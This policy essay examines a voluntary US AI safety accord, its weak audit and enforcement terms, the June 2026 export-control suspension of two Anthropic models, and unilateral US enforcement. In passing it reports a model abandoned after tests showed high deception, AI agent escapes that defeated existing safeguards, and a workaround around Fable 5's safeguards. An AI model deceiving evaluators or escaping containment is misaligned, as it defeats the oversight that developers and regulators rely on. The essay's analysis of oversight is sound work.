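Only the external layer comes close to verification, and there the developer chooses the auditor, who reports to the developer's own board. The accord does not require anyone to publish the results, and Business Standard notes that it sets no common auditor or testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit or what independence means. An auditor could therefore help design a company's controls and then approve them, or examine so few of them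 that customers mistake a narrow result for a general endorsement. Both problems are real, although Desai's firm sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules.

### A test from foreign-investment reviews

Connor Martin, a former deputy director of the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, applied the committee's legal standard to the accord in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. When the committee makes an agreement with a company to reduce a security risk, the law requires the agreement to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable.

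Martin's main objection on effectiveness is that the companies' incentives have not changed. Anthropic's revenue grew by more than 1,000 percent in 2025, to $4.6 billion, but it made an operating loss of $8 billion. A company in that position has little commercial reason to move staff and computing power from stronger models to safer ones, unless it would lose more from a safety failure than from falling behind.

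Verification requires an obligation precise enough to test. The signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" set up the four layers, and Martin says a government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody could prove such a statement false. That is a little harsh, because The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a firmer closing line, "each of our companies are committed to doing this". But even a firm promise of "robust internal controls" is hard to check when the accord does not define the phrase, as the governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky points out in Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*.

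The accord gives no outside body regular information, so monitoring would depend on what the companies decide to disclose. It also sets no consequences for a breach. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the companies would police one another. They have a motive to expose a rival's failures, but they can't see inside its laboratories. The only thing the companies say they "will" do is meet regularly to agree on standards, and those meetings carry a legal risk. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that plaintiffs have already sued developers under antitrust law for allegedly coordinating to slow AI development.

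### The case for a voluntary accord

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the accord far better than waiting years for an international agreement that would probably never happen. Sanger (2026), the reporter who quotes him in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, agrees that such agreements are slow, noting that the Biden administration needed about 18 months to get China to accept one sentence saying that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

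Developers also know their models better than any regulator, and sometimes act on what they find. Shortly before the signing, OpenAI abandoned a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own tests showed high levels of deception. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has compared the task with finance, where regulators worked out risk models with the industry.

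The accord could also be a starting point for law, since, according to its text, it "may make sense to codify these steps". Crowell & Moring notes that the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, contains many of the same principles and that Illinois already requires safety audits. In October California passed laws creating a process for validating AI auditors, which could fill part of the gap Desai describes.

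The precedent is discouraging, however. President Biden obtained similar promises from many of the same companies in 2023. Ben Buchanan, who helped write them, told Sanger that the Biden White House knew that pledges alone would not be enough and followed them with an executive order, which Trump later revoked. Sanger also notes that, by the companies' own accounts, their existing safeguards failed in this summer's escapes.

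AI Central criticizes the accord on different grounds, arguing that every signatory already had all four layers, so a law based on it would cost them nothing while burdening smaller competitors. If that is right, the accord changed very little on the day it was signed. But an independent audit of a company's whole system of controls differs from an evaluation of one model, and the signatories later agreed to hire auditors by a fixed date.

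### What has happened since September

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Clayton. El Cronista found nothing in the early announcements that gave it a role in enforcing the accord. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that Clayton spoke of a "protocol and path" for carrying out the commitments after the task force's first meeting. Scott Kupor, a vice chair, suggested that auditors could report to company boards while the government kept the ability to check compliance and enforce the rules. "We're not just going to sit around," he said in an interview covered by MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

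The companies accepted their first deadlines at a meeting with the task force in early December. The dates come from a White House statement reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | Commitment | Could outsiders tell whether it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only if the company describes the team |
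| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Yes, if the company names the auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls | Yes |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Only if the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance | Only if the company reports it, and a company that misses the date may still have aimed to meet it |

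These dates make the accord easier to monitor, because journalists can ask each company in January who its auditor is. But the commitments remain voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The task force is due to report 120 days after its creation, around the start of February, so it will probably have to recommend a role for government before any auditor has reported.

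The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a separate American body, already has the power to compel answers. On 30 September it disclosed an investigation into how OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers contain their agents and what they disclose. AI Central reports that the FTC plans to demand documents and testimony from OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. The investigation could uncover facts that METR had no right to demand. It could also make developers more reluctant to invite evaluators in, if they expect the evaluators' notes to reach an investigator.

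### Two models switched off

In early June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its most powerful model, Claude Mythos 5. Fable had extra safeguards and passed certain questions about cybersecurity and biology to another model. On 2 June, ten days before the suspension, Trump had ordered a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models before release.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It was an export-control directive, which governments normally use to restrict sales of sensitive goods abroad. Anthropic needed permission before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) emphasises that the government did not order a general shutdown. But Anthropic could not apply a nationality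 rule at short notice, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order*, so American customers lost access too.

The government let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. On 30 June, after 18 days, it withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

The letter cited national security but gave no specific details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found the workaround, and that Anthropic disputed how serious it was. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls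 on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports a wider concern in Washington that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries could misuse such models.

The directive's restriction by nationality addresses the concern about foreign intelligence better than it addresses the flaw. An American criminal could use a way around Fable's safeguards just as easily, and could have kept using the model if Anthropic had been able to check nationality. The directive also barred some of Anthropic's engineers from the model they might have needed to repair. Anthropic contained the flaw only because it couldn't carry out the order as written and shut the model down for everyone.

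### What changed before the models came back

The companies and officials who settled the dispute have not explained what they changed. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had to convince the White House that it could stop people from getting around the safeguards. The FAA, by contrast, published the changes the 737 MAX needed when it ended the aircraft's grounding. Users of Fable 5 had no comparable way to learn how the model changed between its removal in June and its restoration in July.

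Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for future models. The suspension therefore led to continuing supervision, which a single test before release would not have provided. But nobody has published the test that Fable passed, or a rule for deciding which updates need approval. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still asking the administration to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models.

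The order also affected OpenAI, which had not received it. The company limited the release of GPT-5.6 to partners the administration had approved. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". Anthropic did not dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted them to do so under a statute, through a transparent process "grounded in technical facts", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

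Evidence mattered more because Anthropic and the administration were already in conflict. Anthropic was suing the Pentagon, which had moved in March to designate it a supply-chain risk after contract talks failed. Officials may have had a sound technical reason for the June order, but outsiders could not tell whether they did or were putting pressure on a company the administration disliked. Ghaffary and Eastland also report doubts about whether export-control law can cover access to a model.

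Foreign users had even less recourse. An expert quoted in Cyber Daily's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) expected the decision to "reverberate" across the Asia-Pacific region. The French digital council's warning about cut-offs and the G7's talks on trusted partners mostly concerned dependence on American models. A foreign government could accept that Fable had a dangerous flaw and still object that Washington had decided alone, without showing its allies the evidence.

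### Enforcement by one country

The United States can act this way because other countries depend on its companies for advanced chips and access to the strongest models. Chip controls mainly delay future models, but the June order changed a system that people were already using. The United States imposed the June suspension with a single letter, whereas the coordinated supplier sanctions that Trager proposes would require several governments to agree.

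The US government has changed its policy on chip exports several times. At the end of his term, President Biden issued a rule on exports of advanced chips to most of the world, which would have given the United States leverage in deals with individual countries. Days before the rule was due to take effect in May 2025, the Trump administration was preparing to repeal it, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). That November, the White House reportedly blocked sales of Nvidia's B30A chip to China (Transformer's *A federal AI backstop is not as insane as it sounds*). A month later, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200 for a fee. None of these decisions depended on whether the buyer's country had AI safety laws.

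This makes the United States a global enforcer only in a limited sense. The foreign customers who lost access to Fable 5 had broken no agreed rule, and their governments had no part in the decision. The American officials who rejected global governance of AI in India in February also urged other countries to adopt American technology for the sake of their own "AI sovereignty" (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Countries that followed this advice by relying on Anthropic's newest models lost access to them four months later.

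Kupor's suggestion would combine the two American approaches. If auditors under the accord had to report serious findings to the government, the Commerce Department could base a suspension on evidence from outside both the company and the administration. It could also publish a summary of the problem and the repair needed to end the suspension. Companies would probably share less with an auditor whose report could lead to a product's suspension, so the government would also need a right to see what the auditor had seen. Foreign governments would still depend on American judgement, but their own experts could examine the reasons for it.

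### Models beyond Washington's reach

Anthropic could obey the June order quickly because customers used both models through its own service or partners such as Amazon's cloud. An order cannot recall published weights, so the United States would have to restrict an American developer before publication, and it has no comparable power over Chinese developers. Chip controls are also a weak substitute when companies don't need American hardware. NDTV Profit reported at the time that Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, was running a large open-source model without any foreign chips.

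Suspensions also give customers a reason to choose models that Washington cannot switch off. Fable was suspended for 18 days, about 5 percent of a year, which is far more downtime than a bank or hospital could accept from a service it depends on. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers to consider checking users' nationality. Such checks would let American customers keep access during another suspension but make American models even less reliable for everyone else. Critics quoted by NDTV Profit said the shutdown had already given Chinese open-source developers valuable time.

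The effect is limited because most of the strongest models cannot be downloaded, and a customer who leaves them for a downloadable one loses some capability. Many foreign companies will probably keep using American models and hold a downloadable one in reserve. Washington could reduce the incentive to leave by publishing the grounds on which it would suspend a model and by giving foreign customers notice when the danger allows.
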